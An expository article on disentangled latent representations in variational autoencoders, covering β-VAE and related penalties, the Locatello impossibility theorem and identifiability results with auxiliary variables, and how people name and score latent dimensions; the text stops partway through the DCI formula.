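# Interpreting disentangled latent representations with and without prior semantic concepts

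## Latent representations, disentanglement and what it means to interpret a dimension

In representation learning, a branch of machine learning, a model learns from data how to describe each data point compactly. The model is usually a neural network, and the description is a short list of numbers called the *latent representation* of that input. Each number is one *latent dimension*, and the space of all possible lists is the *latent space*. The numbers are called latent, or hidden, because nobody measures them when collecting the data. They arise during training and carry no labels. A representation is *disentangled* when different latent dimensions track different underlying properties of the data, which might let a person interpret it one dimension at a time. Interpreting a dimension means saying what it stands for and giving evidence for that claim.

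### An example with known answers

*dSprites*, a dataset that Matthey, Higgins and colleagues released in 2017, contains 737,280 images of 64×64 pixels. Each image shows one white shape on a black background. A computer program drew them, varying the shape (square, ellipse or heart), its size (6 values), its rotation (40 values), and its horizontal and vertical position (32 values each). Each combination occurs exactly once.

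The *input features* of such data are the observed variables, in this case the 4,096 pixels. The *factors of variation* are the quantities that differ between images and help generate them: shape, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. A single pixel carries little information about any factor, because moving the shape slightly changes many pixels. A *semantic concept* is a property that people recognise and can name, such as "size".

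In dSprites every factor is also a concept, because people chose the factors and wrote the program. In other data, a factor may not match any concept people use. Whitney (2016), in *Disentangled Representations in Neural Models*, imagines a model of share prices in which the most independent latent dimension blends public opinion from the news, consumer confidence and estimates of whether the US Federal Reserve will raise interest rates. That dimension might be the best available description of how prices vary, but people would find it harder to interpret than three separate dimensions, one for each ingredient. Disentanglement and interpretability are therefore different properties, though they tend to go together for images and sound, where human perception is good at working out what generated a scene.

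### The autoencoder and the variational autoencoder

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks trained together. The *encoder* maps an input to its latent representation, and the *decoder* maps that representation back to a reconstructed input. For dSprites, the encoder might reduce an image's 4,096 pixels to ten numbers, from which the decoder reconstructs the image. Training adjusts both networks to bring the reconstruction close to the original. Ten numbers cannot in practice encode 4,096 arbitrary pixel values, so the networks can reconstruct the images accurately only by exploiting regularities, such as the fact that every image contains exactly one shape.

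This training goal imposes no order on the latent space. The encoder could map neighbouring positions of the shape to distant points, and a flexible enough decoder would still redraw each image correctly. Kingma and Welling (2013), who introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE) in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, noted that good reconstruction alone is not enough for a useful representation.

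Their model replaces the single point with a probability distribution. For an image x, the encoder outputs two numbers per latent dimension, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Together these describe a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution over latent values, q(z | x). The model then draws a random sample from it,

z = μ + σε,

where ε is fresh noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The decoder takes z and outputs a distribution over images, p(x | z), whose average can serve as the reconstruction. Anyone who needs a single latent representation for an image usually takes the means and leaves out the noise.

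Training also uses a *prior*, p(z), a distribution over latent values that the designer fixes beforehand. It is normally a standard Gaussian in every dimension, with the dimensions independent of one another. For each image, training maximises

E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

The expression on the left is the log-probability that the decoder assigns to the original image, averaged over samples from the encoder's distribution. It rewards faithful reconstruction. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Subtracting it penalises encoder distributions that differ from the prior. The whole expression is a lower bound on the log-probability of the image under the model, so it is usually called the evidence lower bound.

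For Gaussians the divergence has a simple formula, which contributes one term per dimension:

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

If the encoder outputs μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image, the term is zero and the dimension is pure noise, which gives the decoder no information about the image. If μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 for some image, so samples fall close to 2, the term is about 3.8 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). For a given μ, the term grows as σ shrinks below 1 and the encoding becomes more precise. In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) therefore treat each dimension as a noisy channel, and the average divergence as an upper limit on the information the channels can carry. The noise also gives the latent space some order. A sample for one image can land where another image's samples usually fall, and the resulting reconstruction errors are smallest when neighbouring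 points decode to similar images.

### Two penalties that encourage disentanglement

The β-VAE, which Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) proposed, multiplies the divergence by an adjustable weight β:

E[log p(x | z)] − β KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

With β = 1, this is the ordinary VAE. Raising β above 1 increases the penalty per nat, so training keeps only the information that improves the reconstruction enough to outweigh the penalty. The larger penalty also pulls the encoder's distributions harder towards a prior whose dimensions are independent. Reconstructions therefore tend to lose fine detail.

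Burgess and colleagues offer a hypothesis for why a tighter limit on capacity should align the axes with single factors rather than mixtures of them. Position matters most for reconstructing a sprite, because a shape only a few pixels off target matches the original badly. A model with very little capacity would therefore encode position first, and would add size only once that improved the reconstruction more than a more exact position would. Factors that need different amounts of precision fit most easily on separate dimensions, since the encoder sets its noise level one dimension at a time. The argument depends on the factors contributing unequally, though. Horizontal and vertical position matter about equally to the reconstruction, so the capacity limit alone gives little reason to prefer horizontal and vertical axes to diagonal ones.

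A large β also penalises more than it needs to. To see why, let q(z) be the distribution of latent values over the whole dataset: pick an image at random, then sample from the encoder's distribution for it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, split the average divergence into a sum of three quantities:

- the *mutual information* between images and latent values, which is how much z reveals about the image that produced it;
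- the *total correlation*, KL(q(z) ‖ ∏ⱼ q(zⱼ)), which compares the joint distribution of the dimensions with the distribution they would have if they were independent;
- the *dimension-wise divergence*, Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ)), which is how far each dimension, taken over the whole dataset, strays from its prior.

Total correlation is zero exactly when the dimensions are statistically independent, meaning that knowing some of them gives no information about the rest. It would be large if two dimensions both encoded horizontal position. As Chen and colleagues remark, the name is unfortunate, because the quantity measures all dependence, not just correlation.

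The β-VAE puts its extra weight on all three quantities, including the information that the decoder needs. Two other models single out the total correlation. FactorVAE, from Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, keeps the VAE objective and subtracts γ times the total correlation. The β-TCVAE of Chen and colleagues applies the weight β to the total correlation alone. In terms of the three quantities, the penalties have these weights:

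| Model | Mutual information | Total correlation | Dimension-wise divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| β-VAE | β | β | β |
| FactorVAE | 1 | 1 + γ | 1 |
| β-TCVAE | 1 | β | 1 |

FactorVAE and β-TCVAE thus have the same objective when γ = β − 1. They differ in how they estimate the total correlation, which depends on the whole dataset and takes too long to compute exactly at every training step. FactorVAE takes a batch of latent vectors and shuffles each dimension separately across the batch, which breaks any dependence between dimensions. A discriminator network learns to distinguish the original vectors from the shuffled ones, and its outputs are used to estimate the total correlation. β-TCVAE uses a weighted calculation on each batch and needs no extra network.

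A representation can have independent dimensions without being disentangled. As Kim and Mnih point out, an encoder that ignores its input has a total correlation of zero but encodes nothing, so penalizing total correlation is meaningful only alongside the reconstruction term. Higgins and colleagues add that classical methods such as principal component analysis readily produce independent dimensions, but these generally do not line up with the factors that generated the data.

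### What counts as disentangled

For the sprite's position alone, one representation stores the horizontal coordinate h in one dimension and the vertical coordinate v in another, while a second stores h + v and h − v. Both hold the same information, since the sum and difference determine h and v, and a decoder can redraw the image from either. Only the first is disentangled, because moving the sprite sideways changes both dimensions of the second.

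Researchers share this intuition but have not agreed on a definition. Kim and Mnih require that a change in one dimension correspond to a change in one factor, and that the dimension respond little to other factors. The definition in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) requires each latent variable to encode information about at most one factor, which allows several variables to share a factor. Rotation is a natural example. An angle returns to its starting point after a full turn, so its sine and cosine together describe it more smoothly than one number can, though neither dimension would then mean "rotation" on its own.

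Cunningham (2026), in *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA*, gives a purely statistical definition in which an encoder disentangles the data if its output dimensions are mutually independent. The definition doesn't refer to named factors, and a dimension can satisfy it without representing anything a person would recognise.

### Latent traversals

The common way to inspect a latent dimension is a *latent traversal*, which means changing that dimension while holding the others fixed and observing the decoded output. For example, one encodes an image of a heart, then replaces the value of a single dimension with a series of values, typically from −3 to 3, which covers nearly all of a standard Gaussian. One then decodes each altered representation and compares the resulting images. If the heart grows but otherwise stays the same, the dimension appears to control size.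 If it grows and rotates, the dimension mixes two factors. If nothing changes, the decoder does not use the dimension, at least near this starting point.

A traversal probes the decoder around one input, so its result can depend on the input and the range. In *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026) apply traversals to tables as well as images. They prefer a range centred on the encoder's mean for the input. A fixed range can miss the region where the encoder places that input.

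A traversal produces a row of images or, for a table, a series of reconstructed rows. The word "size" comes from the viewer who interprets them.

### Fixing, naming and checking

Interpreting a latent space involves three separate tasks: fixing which axes the model uses, naming each axis, and checking that the name is accurate. Each task can use *prior semantic knowledge*, meaning any information about concepts that comes from outside the unlabelled data.

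Fixing the axes means deciding, for instance, whether the dimensions are h and v or h + v and h − v. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) proved in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that unlabelled data cannot determine this without further assumptions about the model and the data. Known concepts can provide the missing information. In *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning*, Łazęcka and Szczurek (2026) start from models whose latent space can be stretched and rotated without changing how well the model describes the data. They use that freedom to align each dimension with an observed variable, such as a clinical measurement or an experimental condition.

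That method uses concepts explicitly, but they can also enter through the choice of settings. Higgins and colleagues suggest tuning β with weakly labelled data or, if there are no labels, by visual inspection. With visual inspection, the training objective contains no concepts, but a person who can recognise size and rotation chooses which trained model to keep.

Naming assigns a semantic concept to a dimension once the axes are in place. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (Barami, Berman and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for video, audio and time series, reports that researchers have typically matched dimensions to factors by hand, even when labels were available. It automates this step in two ways. One method trains a classifier to predict each labelled factor from the latent values and records which dimensions the classifier relies on. The other swaps some dimensions between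 two samples, decodes the results and uses a pretrained judge to identify which factor changed. In both methods, the names come from an existing list of factors. For videos without labels, the benchmark uses a vision-language model, a network trained on images together with text, to propose the factors and their possible values. The names then still depend on prior knowledge, but it comes from that model's training.

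Checking a dimension's name, such as "size", means testing whether the dimension responds to size and nothing else, including in images other than the one that suggested the name. In 2018, Kim and Mnih considered inspecting traversals too slow and subjective for comparing methods, but they saw no other viable option for data whose factors are unknown. When the factors are known, researchers can compute disentanglement scores against them. *Network Dissection* (2017) similarly measures how well single units in image-recognition networks match a broad set of visual concepts that people have labelled. Its premise is that the notion of disentanglement "rests on the human perception" of what counts as a mixed-up concept. Such a check can confirm only the concepts in its set, so it cannot recognise a unit that tracks something real but unlisted.

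A wrong interpretation can come from any of the three tasks, and each calls for a different remedy. Suppose someone reports that a dimension of a dSprites model means "distance from the viewer". The axis may blend size with rotation, in which case no name will fit and the axes need fixing. Or the axis may track size cleanly, and the person has read it as distance because a shrinking shape looks like a receding one, even though the program that drew the images has a setting for size but none for depth. Or the report may rest on traversals from a single heart, and nobody has checked what the dimension does to a square.

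## Why unlabelled data do not determine the axes

A model can store a sprite's position along diagonal axes instead of horizontal and vertical ones. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) proved that a similar freedom exists whenever a model has two or more independent latents and an unrestricted decoder. Collecting more data does not remove this freedom. Two Gaussian latents are enough to show the main idea.

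### Rotating two Gaussian latents

Suppose z₁ and z₂ are independent standard normal variables, and a decoder g turns each pair of values into an image. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new latents:

w₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and w₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

The variables w₁ and w₂ each have mean 0 and variance ½ + ½ = 1. Their covariance is half the difference between the variances of z₂ and z₁, which is zero, and jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent. So they are also independent standard normal variables. The point z = (2, 1), for example, becomes w = (2.12, −0.71). Both points lie at a squared distance of 5 from the origin, and the density of a standard Gaussian depends only on that distance, so the two are equally likely.

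A second decoder first undoes the rotation and then applies g. Given w = (2.12, −0.71), it recovers (2, 1) and draws the same image as before. Each image is therefore equally likely under both models. If z₁ controls the sprite's horizontal position and z₂ its vertical position, the first model is disentangled, while each latent in the second moves the sprite diagonally. No number of unlabelled images can distinguish the two models, and neither can a penalty on total correlation, because the latents are independent in both.

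### The theorem

Gaussians are a special case because rotating a standard Gaussian leaves it unchanged. Two independent latents that are uniform between 0 and 1 fill a square, which becomes a diamond when rotated by 45 degrees. The rotated latents, w₁ and w₂, are no longer independent, because w₂ can vary only slightly when w₁ is near its maximum. The theorem of Locatello and colleagues also covers non-Gaussian cases like this one.

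Let z have d > 1 dimensions and a density that factorises, p(z) = p(z₁) × … × p(z_d), so that the latents are independent. Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f, from the set of possible latent values onto itself, with two properties:

- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z;
- the derivative of every output of f with respect to every input is non-zero almost everywhere, so changing any one of the old latents changes all of the new ones.

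To construct f, the proof replaces each latent with its percentile, converts the percentile to the matching value of a standard normal variable, applies a rotation or reflection that mixes all the dimensions, and then reverses the two conversions. With two uniform latents and the 45-degree rotation, the point (0.9, 0.5) becomes (1.28, 0), then (0.91, −0.91), and finally (0.82, 0.18). Lowering only the first latent to 0.5 gives (0.5, 0.5), so both new latents change. For the mixing step, the proof uses the matrix I − 2vvᵀ, where v is a vector of length 1 whose first entry is √α and whose other entries are all equal. Every α between 0 and 0.5 gives a different matrix with no zero entries, and therefore a different f.

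Any decoder for z can also decode f(z) if it first applies the inverse of f, and the distribution of the data stays the same. A learning method that uses only unlabelled data returns a single representation. If that representation is disentangled with respect to z, it is entangled with respect to f(z), and the data provide no basis for preferring z to f(z).

The theorem requires at least two latents, because a single latent has nothing to mix with. The proof also requires the latents to be independent, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result without that requirement. Most importantly, the theorem concerns arbitrary generative models, so the decoder may be any function. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that independent sources cannot in general be recovered from an unknown nonlinear mixture. The newer theorem adds an explicit construction in which every latent of one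 model depends on every latent of the other.

Locatello and colleagues leave open the possibility of disentanglement in practice, because the processes that generate real data may have structure that suitable assumptions could exploit. The method would then have to favour solutions that match how the data arose. In *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) add that some models may naturally converge to the right solution.

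The VAE has one such preference, because its encoder cannot represent noise that is correlated between dimensions. Suppose the noise has standard deviation 0.1 in z₁ and 0.5 in z₂. After a 45-degree rotation, the noise in the two dimensions has a correlation of 0.92, so the encoder can no longer represent it exactly and the training objective gets worse. If both standard deviations are 0.1, the rotation does not change the objective. Horizontal and vertical position have nearly equal noise levels, so they are close to this second case.

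### An experiment with 12,000 models

To test whether the preferences of existing methods were enough, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models. They used six methods that modify the VAE objective, including β-VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, with six penalty strengths per method, seven image datasets and 50 random seeds for each combination. A seed controls the random choices in training, such as the initial weights, so two runs that differ only in their seed have the same objective and data. They scored each model against the known factors on six measures of disentanglement.

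On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. A good run with a poor penalty strength often beat a bad run with a good penalty strength.

This variability would matter less if people could recognise the good runs without labels. The team compared the disentanglement scores with quantities that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error and the total correlation, and found no clear pattern. They also tried choosing the method and penalty strength on one dataset, where labels were available, and reusing them elsewhere, though this still left the seed to chance. On the same dataset and measure, but with a new seed, the chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly selected model in 80.7% of trials. The figure fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and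 to 54.9% when the measure changed as well.

Stronger penalties generally made the sampled latents less dependent on one another, but they made the encoder's means, which most people read, more dependent. The exception was DIP-VAE-I, which penalises correlations between the means directly.

The later journal version by Locatello and colleagues covers more than 14,000 models, eight datasets and seven measures, and reaches the same conclusions. Both versions evaluate methods from 2017 and 2018, all with ten latent dimensions and the same network architecture, mostly on synthetic images. The results show that those methods were unreliable, but do not establish what methods with other assumptions can do.

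### Order, sign and scale

Even when a method finds the right factors, the order and signs of the latent dimensions remain arbitrary. Swapping dimensions 1 and 3 at the encoder's output and swapping them back at the decoder's input produces the same images, as does flipping a dimension's sign at both points. *What Makes a Latent Space Shared?* (2026), a study of VAEs for motion data, shows that such changes do not affect the reconstructions, the Gaussian prior or the divergence penalty. A model with ten dimensions therefore has 10! × 2¹⁰ arrangements, about 3.7 billion, with the same training objective. A plain autoencoder can also rescale a latent, doubling it at the encoder and halving it at the decoder, though the fixed prior of a VAE discourages this.

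Within a single model these changes are harmless, since a dimension that tracks size still tracks size after it moves to another position in the list. They matter when researchers compare runs, because the first dimension in one run may correspond to the third in another. Lang and colleagues call this *label switching*. Averaging "dimension 1" over ten runs could therefore mix size, rotation and position, so researchers have to match up the dimensions before averaging.

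The order of the latent dimensions is arbitrary because they usually all have the same prior. *PDGMM-VAE* (2026) proves that reordering the dimensions then leaves the VAE objective unchanged, and that this symmetry disappears if every dimension has a different prior. Different priors determine the order only if they are fixed in advance. The model in that paper adapts its priors during training, so a second run could still learn the same priors in a different order.

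Signs do not even have a natural convention. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, ask whether a model should represent an object's horizontal position from left to right or from right to left, and treat order and sign as generally unresolvable. They also distinguish two properties. A representation is *statistically identifiable* if repeated training gives the same result, up to some simple transformation. It is *structurally identifiable* if the result also matches the factors that generated the data. If a method returned the diagonal axes every time, its representation would be statistically but not structurally identifiable.

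### Which transformations survive

The positive results all add assumptions or data that rule out transformations like f. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) gives a general way to work out which transformations remain. Suppose two models produce the same distribution of data. Under some technical conditions, a one-to-one function, called a transition, converts the first model's latents into the second's. The converted latents must have a distribution that the model's assumptions allow. Undoing the transition and then applying the first model's decoder must also give a decoder that the assumptions allow. If only harmless transitions, such as reorderings, meet both requirements, the model is identifiable up to those changes.

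Linear independent component analysis (ICA), a classical method for separating mixed signals, shows how this works. It assumes independent latents and a linear decoder, and one can set every latent's variance to 1. The linear decoder allows any invertible linear transition. Independence and unit variance leave only rotations and reflections, and if at most one latent is Gaussian, only reordering and sign changes remain, a result that goes back to Comon in 1994. This is because rotating non-Gaussian latents generally makes them dependent, as the square and the diamond show. The curved function in the impossibility theorem keeps the latents independent, but a linear decoder cannot undo that function. Sparsity can replace independence in this argument, as in the linear models behind sparse autoencoders, and some results for nonlinear decoders assume that each latent affects only a few input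 features.

Because image decoders are not linear, Nelson and colleagues assume instead that the decoder nearly preserves distances, so that a small step in the latent space produces a change of similar size in the output. They prove that two trained models then agree up to a rotation, reflection or shift, plus a small error, and that linear ICA can remove most of the remaining ambiguity. If the process that generated the data also nearly preserves distances, and the model reconstructs its inputs perfectly, the axes match the true factors.

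A plain autoencoder followed by ICA reached state-of-the-art disentanglement on synthetic benchmarks. Applied to a large model of cell microscopy images, ICA also separated biological variation from technical differences between experimental batches. The method uses no concept labels, but it relies on a geometric condition that Nelson and colleagues describe as difficult to test. Locatello co-wrote both this paper and the impossibility theorem, which leaves room for assumptions of this kind.

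### Auxiliary variables

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, prove that every model whose prior is the same for all data points is unidentifiable. Their *identifiable VAE* (iVAE) places almost no restriction on the shape of the decoder, but it needs a second observed variable u, such as the time of a measurement or a class label, and lets the prior depend on it. The latents must be independent once u is known, and their distributions must change with u.

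Suppose the same two Gaussian latents are recorded in two periods. In the first period, both have variance 1. In the second, z₁ has variance 4 and z₂ has variance ¼. After a 45-degree rotation, w₁ and w₂ are still independent in the first period but have a correlation of −0.88 in the second. The data therefore rule out a model with the rotated axes, because it would break the assumption of independence within each period.

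Khemakhem and colleagues prove that when only the means of Gaussian latents change, no amount of data can determine the axes. For example, if z₁ has mean 3 in the second period and nothing else changes, the rotated latents have means 2.12 and −2.12 and are still independent.

Ruling out curved transformations as well as rotations requires more periods. For n latents whose distributions each have k adjustable parameters, the theorem requires at least nk + 1 distinct values of u, across which the parameters change in sufficiently different ways. Five latents with changing means and variances would need 11 values. The order of the latents and a separate stretching of each one usually remain undetermined. The original paper extended the result to discrete observations, but the proof contained an error and the claim was withdrawn.

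iVAE recovered the latents in a test on simulated data with five latents and 40 time segments of 1,000 samples each. Each learned latent was matched to the true latent it correlated with best, and the correlations averaged above 95%. An ordinary VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE all failed to recover the latents. iVAE needs no semantic knowledge when the auxiliary variable u is the time segment. If u is a class label, somebody has to sort the data into classes first, but nobody has to label the latents themselves.

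Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, extend the transition approach to such cases. In their models, an observed attribute (the role of u) sets the distribution of the latents, and the latents generate the data. The central quantity is the *attribute potential*, the difference between the log-density of the latents under one attribute and under a reference attribute:

log p(z | a) − log p(z | a₀).

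Any transition between two models that agree on the observed attributes must preserve these potentials. In the example with changing variances, the potential is ⅜z₁² − 1½z₂², a sum of one term for each latent. Written in the rotated latents, it contains the product w₁w₂, which independent latents cannot produce. In the example with a shifted mean, the potential is 3z₁ − 4½, which is linear in either set of axes and so does not distinguish them. The potentials, combined with arguments specific to each model, also yield the iVAE result and several results from causal representation learning, where the attributes are experimental interventions.

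The approach also covers attributes that vary too little to determine the whole representation. In one family of models that Yi and colleagues analyse, the attributes may shift the latents along only some directions. The data then determine the part of the representation in those directions, up to a linear map and a shift, but the rest can be arbitrary.

Predicting what happens under a new attribute does not always require fixed axes. If two interventions act on different latents and leave the other mechanisms unchanged, their potentials add. If two models agree on the data from each intervention, and both have potentials that add in this way, they also agree on the two interventions combined, even if their axes differ. Accurate predictions are therefore not evidence that a model has found the right axes.

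### Pairs that share factors

*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) uses pairs of images that share some factors. Between two nearby video frames of a robot arm, for instance, only some joints will have moved. If a sprite moves sideways between two images, one latent changes in a model with horizontal and vertical axes, but both change in a model with diagonal axes. Someone who knows that exactly one factor changed can therefore reject the diagonal axes without knowing which factor it was.

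The theorem assumes that the number of changed factors is known and constant, that the factors are continuous and independent, and that each image determines its factors smoothly. For every factor, there must also be some chance that it is the only factor held fixed in both of two random pairs. With unlimited data, every model that satisfies these conditions and fits the pairs is then disentangled, up to reordering the latents and stretching each one separately.

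In practice the number of changed factors is unknown, so the method estimates it. For each pair of images, it measures how far apart the encoder's two distributions are in each dimension. If the difference in a dimension is below the midpoint between the smallest and largest differences, the method treats that dimension as shared and averages the two distributions so that both images get the same value. The team trained more than 15,000 models on five datasets, including one of photographs of a real robot. The models reliably learned disentangled representations, and the team could choose good ones without ground-truth labels, which had not been possible in the 2019 experiment.

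The pairs contain no names, but they determine what counts as a single factor. If sprites moved only along the diagonals, one diagonal at a time, the same method would favour the diagonal axes.

### Classes with different properties

Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, compare classes of data. In their main example, sharks are predators with sleek bodies, turtles have shells, and both live in the ocean. A table of zeros and ones records which latents depend on which class. The method learns this table together with the latents and favours tables with few ones.

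Comparing two classes separates the properties unique to one class from all the properties of the other. Comparing sharks with turtles separates "shell" from the shark's properties, and "predator" and "sleek body" from "ocean" and "shell". It cannot separate "predator" from "sleek body", because sharks have both and turtles have neither. Separating those two would take further classes, such as a predator without a sleek body and a sleek animal that is not a predator.

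To separate every class-dependent latent, the theorem requires *structural diversity*. For each latent, there must be a group of classes in which only one class has that latent and the other classes together have all the remaining latents. A dataset of only marine animals could not meet this condition for "ocean", since every class would have it. Zheng and colleagues give a similar example of dog breeds that are all furry and all bark. When this condition and some technical ones hold, the class-dependent latents are identifiable up to reordering and stretching each latent separately. Latents that do not depend on class, such as lighting, are separated from the others only as a group.

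The assumptions about the decoder are weak, and the method does not need the 2n + 1 classes that some earlier results require for n latents. In ten simulated trials per setting, it recovered the true latents better than a baseline without the structural conditions. Class labels are themselves semantic knowledge, although Zheng and colleagues describe their data as purely observational. Somebody had to sort the animals into classes such as sharks and turtles, even if nobody labelled features such as shells.

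### Identified but unnamed

None of these theorems determines which word describes a latent. Squires and Ravikumar, Yi and colleagues, and Zheng and colleagues all call their latent variables "concepts", but in the proofs a concept is just a numbered variable. Most of the results also allow each latent to be stretched unevenly and independently of the others, so equal steps along an identified dimension need not be equal steps in the factor, and the sign may be reversed.

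Zheng and colleagues also trained their model on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, and varied one latent at a time, using those with the largest spread. They called one latent "sleeve length" for a pullover and another "heel height" for an ankle boot. These names came from people looking at the pictures, and the theorem does not depend on whether they are correct.

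## Why a separated dimension still has to be named, and where the names come from

Even if a theorem guarantees that one dimension of a dSprites model tracks only the sprite's size, the encoder outputs just a number for that dimension, such as z₃ = 1.7, for each image. Somebody who already has the concept of size, and can find out that z₃ tracks it, has to supply the name.

Disentangled features need not match human concepts, especially when training uses no labels, as Schwalbe (2022) warns in *Concept Embedding Analysis*, a review of methods for finding such concepts inside neural networks. Disentanglement aims for independent factors, but the concepts people use often depend on one another. For example, most people treat age and grey hair as separate concepts, although they vary together.

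### Interpretability as alignment with one person's concepts

*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* describes naming as communication between a model and a particular person. The model encodes an input as a latent representation, while the person sees the same input in terms of their own concepts, such as colour and shape, which they have words for. Communication is possible if a word for one of the person's concepts can also name a latent dimension without changing its meaning.

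To make this precise, the paper imagines giving the person a knob for each concept and a display of the latent representation. If turning the "size" knob moves one number on the display, in a way the person can follow, they can call that number "size". In the simplest case, where the knobs turn independently, the latent dimensions M are *aligned* with the concepts G if each one can be written as

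Mⱼ = μⱼ(G_π(j), Nⱼ).

Here π(j) is the concept that belongs to dimension j, μⱼ is a function and Nⱼ is independent noise. Every concept must have at least one dimension, and two further conditions apply:

- While G_π(j) stays fixed, Mⱼ does not change, whatever happens to the other factors.
- Averaged over the noise, Mⱼ always rises or always falls as G_π(j) increases.

The paper proves that the condition about other factors is equivalent to disentanglement, but a disentangled dimension can still fail the condition about rising or falling. Suppose a latent dimension takes the values 4, 1, 6, 2, 5 and 3 for the six sprite sizes, from smallest to largest. It depends on size alone, so it is disentangled, and a decoder could recover the size from it exactly. But a person who changed the size step by step would see the value jump up and down and could not predict the next one. Most identifiability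 theorems permit uneven stretching, which is less harmful because a continuous, invertible function of one variable always rises or always falls.

When several latent dimensions encode one concept together, as sine and cosine do for rotation, the name applies to the whole block of dimensions. A person must still be able to anticipate how the block will change, and whether they can depends on psychology as well as mathematics. A block that mixes an object's two coordinates may be easy to follow, but one that mixes nose shape with sky colour would not be. The paper suggests user studies to find out which blocks people can follow.

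The same model can be interpretable to one user and not to another, because alignment is relative to a person's concepts. A doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial", which means nothing to most patients. An observer with colour blindness may have no concept that matches a dimension tracking the difference between two wavelengths, even though both wavelengths helped produce the image. The generative factors can also be the wrong target for alignment. For example, nearly everyone can use the concept "red" to describe an apple, though few people understand the biological processes that ripen it.

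Labels from a public dataset record the annotators' concepts, and a user may attach a different meaning to the same word, so the labels alone do not ensure alignment. Alignment need not be perfect, since small differences in meaning rarely disrupt a conversation. A model that sorts apples by ripeness needs aligned dimensions only for the concepts that appear in its explanations. Even with alignment, people may not understand an explanation if they are inattentive or overloaded with information.

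### Naming by looking

In a latent traversal, the researcher reverses this procedure by changing a latent dimension and watching how the concepts change. In a model of faces, the corners of the mouth might rise from one image to the next, and the viewer calls the change "smile". In a model of handwritten digits, the strokes might lean further right, and the viewer calls it "slant". The decoder has changed hundreds of pixel values, and the viewer groups those changes into one property using a concept learned before seeing the model.

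Even with pictures, viewers do not always choose the same name. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, asked students to label the dimensions of several digit models as they adjusted each dimension with a slider. For one dimension, five students wrote "ccw" (counterclockwise), "LR Skew", "Rotation", "rotate" and "skew rotate cw/ccw". These labels describe similar changes, although a skew is not a rotation. For a dimension of a β-TCVAE, the labels were "thickness", "0-1", "closedness" and "2-0". Some students named a property of the strokes, and others named a change from one digit to another.

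With many other kinds of data, changing a dimension produces nothing a viewer can recognise. A traversal of a gene-expression model gives a list of perhaps 20,000 expression levels at each step, and hundreds may rise while others fall. A biologist cannot see "inflammation" in such a list as a viewer sees a smile, and would have to look up what the genes do. In a table of customers, each column has a name, but a small rise in income together with a fall in age and a change of postcode does not match a familiar concept. Ross and colleagues expect that data such as audio, text and medical records will require new ways of showing people what a dimension does. Saliency maps, which have been used on the units of a β-VAE, highlight the input features behind a dimension, but the viewer still has to decide what those features have in common.

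The share-price model that Whitney imagines would have the same problem. Its most independent dimension blends several influences on the market, and traversing it would show many prices moving together in a pattern that investors have no word for.

Whitney also imagines videos in which the colour of each pixel shifts in proportion to the number of letters in the Arabic name of the object shown there. The most disentangled representation would follow this rule exactly, yet Whitney considers it less interpretable than a list of English object names with their colour shifts. A viewer who read Arabic might spot the rule, so interpretability here depends on the user, as the alignment account predicts.

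### Disentanglement scores need the factors in advance

Numerical scores might seem to remove the viewer's judgement. But the five standard ones all compare the latent dimensions with factors that somebody has already listed and measured:

| Score | How it uses the known factors |
|---|---|
| β-VAE score | Generates pairs of inputs that share one factor, and tests whether a simple classifier can identify that factor from the differences between their latent values |
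| FactorVAE score | Generates batches of inputs that share one factor, and tests whether the dimension that varies least identifies that factor |
| Mutual information gap (MIG) | Finds the two dimensions that carry the most information about each factor, and measures the gap between them |
| Separated attribute predictability (SAP) | Finds the two dimensions that best predict each factor on their own, and measures the gap between them |
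| Disentanglement, completeness and informativeness (DCI) | Trains a model to predict each factor from all the dimensions, and examines which dimensions it relies on |

Dervishaj, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are Representation Disentanglement and Interpretability Linked in Recommendation Models?* that the β-VAE and FactorVAE scores require not only labels but also a program that can generate new data with chosen factors. Such a program exists for dSprites, but not for patients or film viewers.

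DCI shows how the labels enter the calculation. Suppose there are M latent dimensions and K factors. After training a predictor for each factor, one records the importance Fᵢⱼ of dimension i for predicting factor j. Dividing each row by its total gives the shares Pᵢⱼ = Fᵢⱼ / Σₖ Fᵢₖ. The disentanglement of dimension i is then

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ.

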